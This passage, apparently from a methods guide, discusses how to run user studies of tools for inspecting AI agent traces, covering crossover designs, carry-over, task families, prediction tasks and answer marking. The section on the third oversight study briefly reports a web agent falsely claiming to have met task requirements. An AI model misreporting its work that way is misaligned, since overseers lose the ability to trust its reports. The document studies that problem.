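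This formula gives a quick check on the AgentGUI study, where people saved an average of 55 seconds per question. For carry-over to have produced all of that saving, people who started with the dashboard would have had to gain 110 seconds more on AgentGUI than people who started with AgentGUI gained on the dashboard. That is implausible when the average question took 145 seconds with the slower interface. A carry-over error of 5 or 10 seconds is plausible, so the exact time saving of 38% is less certain than the conclusion that people were faster with AgentGUI.

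In medicine, researchers often wait between treatments so that a drug can leave the body. Greenwald similarly recommends separating conditions in time, but points out that this works only if the effects are temporary. A week's break might relieve participants' fatigue and blur their memory of a trace, but it won't make them forget that agents sometimes skip steps.

The first half of the session has no carry-over, because nobody has used the other system yet. In the example, comparing only the first times gives 100 − 70 = 30 seconds, the correct answer. However, this between-subjects comparison uses only half the results and no longer cancels out differences between people. With four people per group, as in the AgentGUI study, it would be very imprecise. It is still worth reporting next to the main result, because a large disagreement between the two is a warning sign of carry-over.

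### Including order in the analysis

Balancing the order keeps order effects from biasing the average, but they still add variation to the data. In the example with equal practice, people who start with the tool appear to save 10 seconds, while people who start with the baseline appear to save 50. An ordinary paired test treats this variation as unexplained noise, even though its cause is known. Pollatsek and Well (1995), in *On the use of counterbalanced designs in cognitive research*, show that ignoring counterbalancing in the analysis can make an experiment less likely to detect a real effect.

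Vegas and colleagues recommend a linear mixed model, which estimates several influences on the result at once. For completion time with two systems, it looks like this:

time = a + b × tool + c × period + d × sequence + person + error

"Tool" is 1 for the new tool and 0 for the baseline. "Period" is 0 for the first system a person uses and 1 for the second. "Sequence" is 1 for people who start with the tool and 0 for those who start with the baseline. The "person" term accounts for some participants being generally faster than others, and "error" is the remaining variation. The model is mixed because it combines fixed effects, which are the same for everyone, with a random effect for each person. If the study uses two sets of traces in four sequences, the model should also have a term for the trace set.

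In the example with equal practice, a is 100, b is −30, c is −20 and d is 0. Someone who starts with the baseline should take 100 seconds with it and 100 − 30 − 20 = 50 seconds with the tool, as before. The researchers want to know b, which no longer depends on how many people followed each order.

Vegas and colleagues show how the choice of analysis affected the result of their software testing experiment. Twenty-two students used two techniques for designing tests, and the researchers measured the share of faults the students found. A test that treated the results as coming from different people gave p = 0.267, and a paired test that ignored period and sequence gave p = 0.133. Only the mixed model gave a significant difference at the conventional 0.05 level (p = 0.041), with estimated success rates of 56% and 47%.

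Part of this improvement may be unrelated to period or sequence, because the paired Wilcoxon test uses ranks, while the mixed model uses the actual percentages and assumes normally distributed errors. The example is still a good argument for planning the analysis before collecting data, because a researcher who tried all three methods could report the most flattering of three p-values (0.267, 0.133 and 0.041).

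### Why two periods cannot isolate carry-over

Adding a carry-over term to the model can't isolate carry-over in a study with two systems and two periods. Such a study produces only four averages, one for each system in each order. Estimating the general level, the effect of the tool and the effect of practice uses up three of them, which leaves one comparison that at least three different explanations can account for.

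In the example with unequal carry-over, the tool-first group averaged 70 seconds and then 60, and the baseline-first group averaged 100 seconds and then 60. Each of the following explanations fits these four averages exactly.

- **Carry-over:** The tool saves 30 seconds, and experience with it helps people more on the baseline than experience with the baseline helps them on the tool.
- **Different groups:** The tool saves 15 seconds and practice saves 25 in both groups. The people who started with the tool just happened to be 15 seconds faster in general.
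- **An effect that fades with practice:** The tool saves 30 seconds for people who are new to the task and nothing for people who have already practised.

The mixed model above attributes the difference to the groups and estimates a saving of 15 seconds. If the real cause is carry-over, that estimate is wrong, and the error can't be detected from these four averages. Random assignment makes a large difference between groups unlikely in a big study, but with seven people in each group, a difference of 15 seconds would not be unusual. Which of the other two explanations is right matters to anyone deciding whether to install the tool, because one implies a lasting benefit and the other a benefit only for beginners.

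For many years the standard procedure was to test for carry-over first and discard the second period if the test was positive. Vegas and colleagues explain that this is unreliable because the test compares different people, so it lacks the main advantage of a within-subjects design and easily misses real carry-over. It also gives false alarms. In an analysis they cite of 324 medical trials, testing for carry-over at the 10% level gave 37 positive results for one outcome and 34 for another, when chance alone would produce about 32.

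Vegas and colleagues' own example is open to the same criticism. The sequence term in the testing experiment had p = 0.774, and they conclude that there was no carry-over, but a non-significant result with 22 people shows only that the study did not detect carry-over.

Vegas and colleagues describe a design that can better separate the effect of practice from the effect of having used the tool first. It adds two groups, one that uses the baseline twice and one that uses the tool twice, with new material each time. If using the baseline first makes people 20 seconds faster on the baseline in the second period, and using the tool first makes them 40 seconds faster, the extra 20 seconds probably come from the tool. Another option is to add a third period, so that some people use the tool, the baseline and then the tool again. Both designs need more people or longer sessions, and few developers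 of a new tool will want to assign scarce participants to groups that never see it. An easier safeguard is to run a later study with a different design and check whether it finds the same result.

### Three or more systems

Adding a chatbot condition gives three systems and six possible orders. With four systems, such as a full tool and three reduced versions, there are 24. A small study can't use them all, but it can choose a balanced set with a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column. According to Richardson's *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*, the statistician R. A. Fisher proposed using such grids in experiments in 1925. In a user study, each row is the order for one group of participants and each column is a position in the session, so every system comes first, second and so on equally often.

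The simplest Latin square for three systems has the orders log–chatbot–tool, chatbot–tool–log and tool–log–chatbot. Each system appears once in each position, but the tool comes immediately after the chatbot in two of the orders and never immediately after the log. If people learn something from the chatbot that helps them with the tool, everyone who doesn't start with the tool will have this advantage.

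To balance this as well, each system must follow every other system equally often. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to construct such designs. An even number of systems needs only as many orders as there are systems, while an odd number needs twice as many. Three systems therefore need all six orders, but four systems need only four:

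| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this table, every system immediately follows every other system exactly once. Penn State's course notes, *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, call this property balance with respect to first-order carry-over, meaning the influence of the system used immediately before. The table doesn't balance the influence of systems used earlier.

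The traces need rotating too. With three systems and three sets of traces, researchers can combine each of the six system orders with three arrangements of the sets, which requires 18 participants for one complete round. Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha have published an algorithm that generates these assignment tables for experiments with several factors. A study with four systems also needs four traces per person, and fatigue may become a bigger problem than any imbalance in the order.

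### How software engineers handle order in practice

Vegas and colleagues found in their survey that none of the crossover papers they assessed dealt with carry-over in the design or the analysis. Two papers mentioned it but confused it with learning or fatigue. About 58% used a simple paired test without evidence that period, sequence and carry-over could safely be ignored.

Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, a follow-up with the same main title, examined whether this advice had changed anything. Of the 136 publications that cited the original guidelines, 48 reported suitable experiments, 67 in total. They checked how each experiment handled four threats: practice or fatigue, an advantageous order of treatments, carry-over, and differences between people. The experimenters had properly addressed 29.5% of the threats and completely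 ignored 47%.

Of the experiments, 35.8% properly addressed practice or fatigue, and 38.8% properly addressed the order of treatments. Only two experiments, about 3%, included carry-over in the statistical model. Another six tested for it separately, and 17 acknowledged it as a limitation. No experiment followed the guidelines completely.

The low figure for carry-over is partly excusable because the common two-period design can't isolate it. Ignoring practice effects is harder to defend, since adding a period term takes one extra line of analysis. In nearly 10% of cases, researchers claimed that the design had made a threat negligible. As Frattini and colleagues point out, counterbalancing stops order effects from favouring one treatment, but the effects remain in the measurements and should be included in the model.

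Practice across the field is probably worse than these figures suggest, because every paper in the sample cited the guidelines, so its authors had at least heard of the problem. The experiments were also larger than most studies of agent tools, with a median of 21 participants. Three of the 67 included a break to let the first treatment wear off. One break lasted 30 minutes, another a day, and the third paper did not give the length.

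## Tasks about one agent, several agents and causes

Researchers who ask participants the wrong questions may learn little, even if they balance the order of systems and traces perfectly. Finding out which tool an agent called requires one line of the trace, but finding out why the agent called it may require several lines from different places. A viewer that makes tool calls easy to find may therefore do nothing to help participants explain them. For this reason, tasks are worth sorting into families, which are groups of tasks that require the same kind of analysis.

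### Five task families

The examples below use the rainfall trace and Reverie, where Isabella and Sam are two of the simulated residents.

| Task family | Sample question | Form of the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts about one agent | How many monthly figures did the rainfall file contain? | One value or short phrase: eleven |
| Interactions among agents | How many conversations did Isabella have before noon, and with whom? | A number and a list of names |
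| Causes of an action | Why did the agent divide by 12? | An earlier event and its link to the action: at step 4 the agent took the file to cover the whole year |
| Group phenomena | How did news of the party reach Sam? | A path that names each agent and each occasion on which the news passed |
| Differences between runs | One run gives 55 mm and another gives 60 mm. Where do they first differ? | A stage that both runs reached, and what each agent concluded there |

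When a task asks for a fact, the participant only has to find the right place in the trace, and a keyword search is often enough. Tasks about interactions usually require entries from two or more agents' records. In tasks about causes, the participant has to judge whether one event influenced another, which traces seldom record explicitly. In tasks about group phenomena, the participant doesn't know in advance how many agents or events matter.

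Questions on the same subject can belong to different task families. Zhao and colleagues sorted their AgentGUI questions by subject, such as timing or files. "Which file did the agent write last?" and "Why did it delete the first version?" are both about files, but only the second is about a cause.

To compare runs, participants must first decide which parts correspond. Matching them by step number doesn't work, because one agent may need three tool calls for something that another does in one. While designing InconLens, Yan and colleagues met five developers every two weeks for six months. The developers tended to compare what information each run had obtained by the same stage before looking at how it had done so. InconLens therefore lines up runs by milestones such as "extracted the database schema", whichever script or tool produced the result.

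The developers also wanted to change the level of detail, starting with broad milestones and moving to finer ones. The correct answer to a task can then depend on the level they choose. The two rainfall runs first differ at "calculated the average" with broad milestones, but already at "checked which months the file covers" with finer ones. A study could avoid this ambiguity by giving all participants the same list of milestones to choose from.

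### Why several agents are more than one long trace

A reader can follow a single agent's trace from top to bottom. When several agents act at the same time, often with separate records, the reader has to align their events in time to find out which agent had a piece of information first. This is slow by hand because the records can be long. In an example from Lu and colleagues, one Reverie agent's record from midnight to noon covers 4,000 time points.

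The number of possible relationships also grows faster than the number of agents, because n agents can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five agents have 10 possible pairs, and Reverie's 25 agents have 300. Having five times as many agents therefore means about five times as much to read, but 30 times as many pairs that might have interacted. One AgentLens task defined a gathering as more than three agents doing the same thing in the same place, and 25 agents can form 12,650 groups of four, the smallest size that qualifies.

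Nobody checks all of these combinations, because most pairs of agents are never in the same place. A map or a list of conversations quickly rules those pairs out. A centralised system, where one agent directs all the others, also leaves fewer pairs to check, since 25 agents have only 24 lines of communication. A study should therefore report which agents could communicate as well as how many there were.

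Lu and colleagues describe an agent, Sam Moore, who knew about a Valentine's Day party although nobody had told him. He had been writing in the same room while two other agents, Isabella and Giorgio, discussed it. Sam's list of conversations would not have helped explain this, since he took no part in that one. To work out how he knew, a reader has to combine his memory with the locations of all three agents at that moment.

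The same case also includes a question about why Sam did not join in. Before each such decision, the simulation program sends the language model a description of the situation. Here, the description mentioned that Sam was not very familiar with Giorgio, and the model answered that Sam would not start a conversation.

### AgentLens results by task family

The AgentLens study had nine tasks, T1 to T9. The first six had short answers. Lu and colleagues classed T1 and T2 as single-agent tasks, T3 and T4 as multi-agent tasks, and T5 and T6 as tasks about causes. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 14 participants succeeded.

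| Task | Seconds, AgentLens | Seconds, baseline | Reduction | Correct, AgentLens | Correct, baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1: an agent's characteristics | 8.0 | 12.0 | 33% | 14 | 14 |
| T2: its first action after waking | 44.5 | 88.8 | 50% | 14 | 14 |
| T3: the earliest conversation in a certain place | 20.0 | 92.2 | 78.3% | 14 | 13 |
| T4: how many conversations an agent had in a day, and with whom | 38.2 | 81.6 | 53.2% | 13 | 13 |
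| T5: where an agent first formed a certain memory | 17.8 | 29.4 | 39.4% | 14 | 12 |
| T6: why it had that memory | 51.3 | 180.7 | 71.6% | 13 | 8 |

On the single-agent tasks, everyone succeeded with both systems, so AgentLens's only advantage was speed. On the multi-agent tasks, AgentLens saved more time, but accuracy was almost the same. One participant chose the wrong agent while using the baseline and failed both tasks. Accuracy differed most on T6, where six of the 14 participants failed with the baseline and only one failed with AgentLens. One participant could not find any connection between events in the plain text logs.

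T5 arguably belongs with the tasks about one agent rather than those about causes, because a participant can answer it by finding the first mention of a memory, without working out what produced it. The baseline times fit this reading, since T5 took 29 seconds and T6 took 181. If T5 is moved, T6 is the only short task that provides evidence that AgentLens helps with causes.

Pooling the six tasks hides most of the differences between them, so a developer can't use the pooled figures to predict the time saved on a particular kind of question. The average time per task was 30 seconds with AgentLens and 81 with the baseline, a reduction of 63%, but T6 alone accounts for 42% of the time saved. Averaging the six percentage reductions gives 54%, because it gives T1, where AgentLens saved four seconds, the same weight as T6, where it saved 129.

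Participants answered 98% of the questions correctly with AgentLens and 88% with the baseline, but five of the eight additional correct answers came from T6. Lu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0012 for accuracy across the six tasks, although on four of them the number of correct answers differed by at most one between the two systems.

The other three tasks were about what Lu and colleagues call emergent phenomena, behaviour that nobody programmed into the simulation. Evaluators judged the answers.

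- **T7, topic spread:** Participants traced how a topic passed from agent to agent. Nine of 14 succeeded with AgentLens, in an average of 520 seconds.
- **T8, gatherings:** Participants identified a gathering, the agents involved and the reason for it. Nine succeeded with AgentLens, in an average of 280 seconds.
- **T9, unexpected behaviour:** Participants found an agent behaving unexpectedly and explained why. Eight succeeded with AgentLens, in an average of 499 seconds.

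Nobody succeeded on any of these three tasks with the baseline. Including them widens the gap in pooled accuracy from about 10 percentage points to 27 (86% with AgentLens and 59% with the baseline).

The zeros should be read with some caution, partly because participants may have run short of time. The average times for all nine tasks with AgentLens add up to about 25 minutes, and the six short tasks took another eight minutes with the baseline. If sessions kept to the planned 40 minutes, participants had about seven minutes left to do the other three tasks with the baseline. Those three took almost 22 minutes with AgentLens. Participants may well have given up because the tasks seemed hopeless, but the result doesn't show what they could have done with more time.

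T8 also combines two kinds of analysis, identifying who had gathered and explaining why. Participants using the baseline did only the first, and the paper counts this as failure. Scoring the two parts separately would have shown that participants had trouble finding the cause.

T9 can be about a single agent. One participant noticed that an agent had stayed in his room all day, and traced this to a daily plan that did not include going out. Another found that an agent could observe someone in the next room, as if it could see through the wall. Both participants had to notice something odd before they could explain it. Participants using the baseline found all of the agents' behaviour logical.

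### When the tasks match the tool's features

Each of the six short tasks has a matching feature in AgentLens. One panel lists an agent's characteristics (T1), and event summaries describe what the agent did after waking (T2). Shading between the agents' curves marks conversations (T3 and T4), a topic search finds memories (T5), and a cause-tracing function links an action to earlier events (T6). The topic search, which the baseline lacked, also helps with T7. The circularity objection is that when developers write the tasks for their own tool, a good result may show only that its features work as intended.

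One reply is that the features and tasks match because both come from users. Before building AgentLens, Lu and colleagues asked four developers and four other users to explore Reverie while thinking aloud. The participants had trouble finding out when an agent began to think about an idea and what had caused an action. Lu and colleagues added topic search and cause tracing to solve these problems, so it makes sense to test whether the two features do.

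This reply is good evidence that some people want answers to such questions, but weaker evidence that the mix of tasks is fair, because interviews with eight people can't establish how often each question comes up in practice. Developers also choose which needs their tool will serve, and they have little reason to write tasks about the others. For instance, none of the tasks would reveal that AgentLens doesn't help users compare the agents' spelling.

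Visualisation researchers use "task" both for what participants do in a study and for what a tool should support. From their interviews, Yan and colleagues derived five tasks of the second kind for InconLens: summarise the outcomes of several runs, identify shared milestones, compare results at each milestone, trace the actions that led to a milestone, and show the raw logs. These are a sensible specification for the tool, but if they were used unchanged as study tasks, they would mainly check that people can operate each part of the interface. A fair comparison needs questions that someone with plain logs could also answer, such as "In which runs did the agents never obtain last year's prices?"

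Researchers can reduce circularity by having outsiders write the tasks. They could give only the traces to a few developers who have never seen the tool, and ask them what they would want to know about each run. The study would then use a random sample of these questions, including those that the tool handles badly. This would take a few hours of the developers' time and make a positive result much more convincing.

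It also helps to include tasks on which the tool should make no difference, such as finding the exact wording of an error message. If people do much better with the new tool on these tasks too, the cause is probably something other than the tool, such as easier traces or greater effort with the system they think the researchers built. T1 is fairly close to such a task. All participants answered it correctly with both systems, and the times differed by only four seconds, so there is no sign that people tried much harder with AgentLens.

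Before collecting data, researchers should also write down which task families they expect to improve. If they predict a large saving on questions about causes and none on questions about facts, and the results match, this supports their account of how the tool works much better than a general improvement would.

### Predicting behaviour instead of finding facts

All the tasks so far are about past events. Researchers can also ask participants to predict what an agent will do next. Participants can't look up the answer in the material they have seen, so they need some idea of how the agent makes decisions and must apply it to a new situation. A search box is therefore much less useful for prediction than for retrieving a fact.

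Prediction tasks are common in research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers in this field rely too much on participants' opinions of explanations. They propose tasks with checkable answers and illustrate them with a small game in which the agent controls a soldier who should protect villagers from skeletons.

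| Task | Example | Strength | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the next action | Will the soldier move north, south, east or west, or attack? | Easy to check | Sometimes easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a long plan |
| Predict the goal | Is the soldier trying to protect the villager, kill skeletons or die quickly? | Easy to check, because the researchers set the goal | Requires a separately trained agent for each goal |
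| Predict the sub-goal | Is the soldier heading for the nearest bridge or the skeletons' cave? | Useful for understanding long runs | Nobody has an agreed definition of the true sub-goal |
| Find a change that alters the action | What would have to be different for the soldier to attack? | Easy to check | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

In one example, a soldier moves north to protect a villager. If the villager were three tiles closer, the soldier would have time to attack the nearest skeleton instead.

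The task about changes comes closest to a question about causes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a more direct task, in which 70 people had to identify which features of an agent's surroundings had led it to do something unexpected or undesirable. Of these people, 37 received the explanations the study was testing.

Explanations can contain the answer, as the written summaries in some analysis tools do. Gyevnar and Towers warn that this happens when an explanation names the next action, or when it describes what would have changed the action and participants have to find such a change. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) has a related weakness. Its participants read explanations of two agents that search for disaster victims, and were asked to choose an agent's next move "according to the explanation". A correct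 answer shows that a participant understood the explanation, but if the explanation was wrong about the agent, the participant would be wrong about it too.

### The StarCraft study and the value of a group without explanations

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) is an influential study that used next-action prediction, with 120 people and an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The explanations linked each action to its expected effects and to the agent's goals. For example, someone who asked why the agent had not built barracks would learn that its goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings later, and that it needed more supply depots for this.

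Participants first watched five short clips. Three of the four groups could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. One group received short causal explanations, another received detailed causal explanations, and the third received simpler explanations that only named a relevant quantity the action was likely to increase. The fourth group watched without explanations. Everyone then saw eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. Four of these could be explained by a chain of causes from the first five clips, while the other four required participants to combine several chains.

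A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none, so the maximum was 16. Mean scores were 10.9 with short causal explanations, 10.2 with detailed ones, 9.0 with the simpler kind and 8.5 with no explanation. Short causal explanations led to significantly higher scores than the simpler kind (p = 0.034) or no explanation (p = 0.006). Participants did slightly worse on the clips that required a new combination. The causal explanations had no significant effect on trust in the agent.

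A participant who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, almost the same as the average for participants without explanations. Madumal and colleagues repeated the analysis with no points for "I don't know", and the group means fell by at most 0.1. This implies that participants chose that answer only a few times in 960 predictions. Most people without explanations evidently guessed when they didn't know.

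Gyevnar and Towers recommend a group without explanations in every study. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) shows how much difference such a group can make. Its 81 participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down around obstacles, some of which were dangerous. In the first round, the program decided which obstacles were dangerous only after a participant had answered, so that the answer was always wrong and everyone had something to learn. Participants then saw the correct answer, with or without an explanation, and made two more predictions.

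With the new explanations, which described the influence of the dangerous obstacles, 86% of participants got both predictions right. Without any explanation, 55% did, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. This second group had learned from watching the agent, and many said so when they explained their choices. Comparing only with chance would have made the benefit of the explanations look about twice as large, at 61 percentage points instead of 31.

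Learning from outcomes can matter even more in a longer task. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) analyses data from an experiment in which people predicted which of four areas an agent would attack at each of 14 decisions. After each prediction, they saw the agent's choice and an explanation of it, so later predictions reflect practice as well as the explanations.

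### Goal prediction with 100 participants

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) later used goal prediction as the task in a user study. The researchers trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants saw 16 situations from the game, four with each type of explanation, and chose the agent's goal from these four. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

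| Type of explanation | Correct goal |
| --- | --- |
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Text that states its next action | 28.7% |
| Picture that highlights what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

As with AgentLens, accuracy differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Participants with the reward chart identified the goal of losing a life 50.5% of the time but were close to chance on the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could recognise it from a minus sign. Participants with the text about the next action identified survival 46.5% of the time, but they chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers, more often than any other goal, so part of that score probably reflects a preference for that answer.

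The highlighted pictures misled participants, whose most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants also tended to be overconfident. With the next-action text, only 21% of the answers they felt very confident about were correct.

This study is also open to the circularity objection. Towers is the lead developer of the video and the reward chart, the only two explanations designed to cover the agent's future behaviour, which a question about goals requires. The other two explain a single action and might do better on a different task. The video also shows the agent playing, so people may have recognised the goal much as they would from watching more of the game. However, the reward chart's result was modest, so the task did not guarantee success for the lead author's own methods.

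Researchers could adapt goal prediction to agents that run on language models by giving several copies of an agent different instructions, removing the instructions from the traces, and asking participants to match each trace to its instruction. Next-action prediction is harder to adapt because, as Yan and colleagues point out, the same agent can behave differently on identical input. If an agent is restarted 20 times from the same point and searches the web 14 times but opens a file the other six, even someone who understands it perfectly can expect to be right only about 70% of the time. Researchers could instead ask participants to estimate how often the agent will choose each action, and compare those estimates with the 20 repetitions.

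## Measuring accuracy and completion time

Accuracy and completion time both depend on choices by the researchers, and these choices can reverse a result. For example, researchers have to decide whether "the agent didn't check the file" is a correct account of the rainfall mistake, and what time to record for a participant who ran out of time.

### Closed questions

A closed question has a limited set of possible answers, such as a list of options or a number. Marking is quick and requires no judgement if only one answer is defensible.

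Guessing raises accuracy scores on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so someone who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score 60% + 40%/4 = 70%. With k options, an observed accuracy of A corresponds to knowing a share (A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k) of the answers. Guessing also shrinks the difference between two systems. Scores of 70% and 85% on four-option questions correspond to knowing 60% and 80% of the answers, so a 20-point difference in knowledge appears as a 15-point difference in scores. This correction is approximate, because people can often rule out some of the options.

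Questions can also be too easy or too hard to show a difference. In a ceiling effect, almost everyone answers correctly with both systems, as on the simplest AgentLens tasks. In a floor effect, almost everyone fails with at least one system.

In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) report a clear floor effect for their baseline, a command-line viewer. Their own tool draws a coding agent's run as a graph in which repeated actions share a node. Five participants had ten minutes with each system to complete five tasks, which involved searching sets of 25 traces for features such as a command that occurred at least 20 times or a tool result longer than 20,000 characters. They gave 21 correct answers out of 25 with Graphectory Viewer and two with the baseline.

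The gap is large but hard to interpret. In the collection that Jyu and colleagues released, traces from the same agent and model average about 92,000 lines, so each set of 25 traces probably had over two million lines. That is too much to read in ten minutes, but a short script could find long tool results in either set. Participants all used the command-line viewer first, so any practice effect would have improved results with the new tool. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that the order was fixed and that the tasks may favour visual search.

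A pilot study with the baseline can identify questions that are too easy or too hard. If roughly half to three quarters of participants answer a question correctly in the pilot, there is room for the new tool to do better or worse.

### Marking free answers

Open-ended questions make guessing harder, but researchers need a marking scheme to score the answers. Suppose participants have to explain why the agent's figure for average monthly rainfall was wrong. They could earn one point for noticing that August was missing, one for identifying the agent's false note that the file covered the whole year, and one for spotting that it divided by 12 instead of 11. A vague answer such as "the agent miscalculated" would earn no points. The scheme should also include a rule for answers that mix true and false claims, because otherwise participants can gain points by listing every possible error.

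Hutter and Pradel graded the answers in AgentStepper's comprehension task. Scores were similar with and without the tool, but that result depends partly on how they awarded points, because a coarse grading scheme can hide a real difference in understanding.

Researchers sometimes realise only after a study has begun that a task has another defensible answer. In the second of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants judged whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct, and could also choose "Insufficient information to confirm". The researchers had planned to count only "yes" or "no" as correct, but realised during the study that "insufficient" was a valid response to several tasks. One of them decided which tasks these were before the analysis. This was better than deciding afterwards, but it would have been better to run a pilot first.

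Graders should not know which system a participant used, because they may read a vague answer more generously if it came from their own tool. Someone who isn't grading can hide the system by putting all the answers in one file, shuffling them and removing references to the interface. A phrase copied from the tool's summary can still give the system away, so researchers can check the blinding by asking graders to guess which system each answer came from. If the graders are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

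Two graders should mark at least some of the same answers independently. The percentage of identical marks can be misleading, since two graders who each accept 80% of answers at random will agree 68% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two graders agree on 90% of answers, alpha is only about 1 − 0.10/0.32 = 0.69.

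### Counting faults without an answer key

In open-ended fault finding, participants report everything they think went wrong. This is closer to a developer's real work than a quiz is. DiLLS is the main example among agent tools.

Sheng and colleagues recruited 12 people who had developed multi-agent systems for research, three of whom also had industry experience. To find suitable traces, they ran 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, through Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs four others. They chose four failed cases of similar difficulty, judged by the number of agents, actions and operations involved. In one, the agents had to work out how many more questions in the first table of a 2001 article were about dogs than about owners.

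Each participant had a different one of the 12 possible pairings of cases and systems, so three people reviewed each case with each system. Participants had 20 minutes per case and thought aloud. At the end, they explained the errors they had found and suggested fixes. The paper explains how the cases were balanced but not the order in which participants used the two systems.

Participants found an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the baseline (p < 0.05), for totals of 44 and 27. Three of the paper's authors sorted the failures into four types: impractical plans, skipped actions, badly assigned operations and operations an agent failed to complete. DiLLS helped most with impractical plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see without an overview of the run.

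The totals count what people reported, and some of the reports may have been false. Suppose a run has three real faults. One participant reports two of them and nothing else. Another reports the same two, plus two things that were not faults. The second has twice the count but understood the run less well. Researchers with an answer key can report two separate measures:

- **Recall** is the share of real faults that a participant found. Here it is 2/3 for both people.
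- **Precision** is the share of a participant's reports that were real faults. It is 100% for the first person and 50% for the second.

Sheng and colleagues had no answer key because, they explain, diagnosis depends on a person's experience and opinions, which makes a ground truth difficult to provide. Asking participants for evidence and a proposed fix probably discouraged careless reports, but people can also find evidence for a wrong diagnosis, so it is unclear how many of the 17 extra reports with DiLLS were correct.

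Participants agreed with each other more when they used DiLLS, which is some indirect evidence of quality. All three reviewers of a case identified 58% of the failures with DiLLS and 20% with the baseline. The share that only one reviewer identified was 17% with DiLLS and 50% with the baseline.

These percentages come from small numbers of items. The only totals that fit both the percentages and the number of reports are 12 items with DiLLS and 10 with the baseline, so all three reviewers agreed on seven of the 12 items with DiLLS and two of the 10 with the baseline. The items must be broader than single faults, because 12 items with this pattern of agreement account for only 29 of the 44 reports. They are probably types of failure within a case. If so, two reviewers who criticised different parts of a plan would count as agreeing.

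Agreement also tends to rise when people report more. If participants had named failure types at random, at the rates these totals imply, all three reviewers would have named about 24% of the items with DiLLS and 6% with the baseline. The observed agreement is well above both figures, so chance doesn't fully explain it.

Another explanation is that the status labels in DiLLS, which a language model assigns, led participants to identify the same failure. Three people who follow the same label may agree on a failure even if the label is wrong. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model's summaries can contain errors.

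One participant questioned the display when the system marked the agents' attempt at a new plan as progress. She noticed that they had again found the address of the article but not the information in it. After checking the details, she concluded that the agents had judged their progress without considering everything they already knew. Her example shows that a user can catch a wrong label, but this one case doesn't measure how often users do.

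### Trials in which the summary is wrong

A study can measure this directly by including some traces that the tool summarises wrongly. For the rainfall trace, half the participants could see a correct summary of step 4, and the other half an incorrect summary stating that the agent had confirmed the data were complete. Everything else would stay the same. Real errors by the summarising model are better than invented ones, which may be unusually easy or hard to notice. Researchers should warn all participants that summaries can be wrong, as a responsible developer would warn users.

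User studies of tools that summarise agent logs should report accuracy separately for correct and wrong summaries. Suppose people are right 75% of the time with a plain log, 95% with a correct summary and 40% with a wrong one. If a share q of summaries is wrong, accuracy with the tool is (95 − 55q)%, which falls below 75% once q exceeds 20/55, or about 36%. A developer who knows how often the summaries are wrong can then work out whether the tool is worth using.

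If half of the summaries in a study are wrong, participants will soon learn to ignore them. If only one in 20 is wrong, a small study will collect very few answers from tasks with a wrong summary. About one in four may be a reasonable compromise, although participants would still be more suspicious than they would be at work.

The third study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* is close to this design. Twelve people each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong, four with a new interface and four with a baseline. The new interface had a checklist of the task's requirements. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had falsely claimed to meet it.

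Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the baseline, a difference of two judgements out of 48. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their mean confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the baseline. This estimate is imprecise, but it suggests the ticks may have reassured people who should have kept checking. Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar.

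### When experts disagree about the cause

Answer keys can also be wrong, or give only one answer to a question that has several. In studies of failed runs, the question is often which agent and which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes Who&When, a data set of failed runs labelled with both. Three annotators each spent 23 to 31 hours on the labels. Often several agents had made mistakes in the same run, and the annotators had to choose the most serious mistake.

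In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people with at least a year's experience of debugging such systems labelled another set of failures. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement (alpha) was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. Since experienced people disagreed this much, a participant who contradicts the answer key may still have understood the trace.

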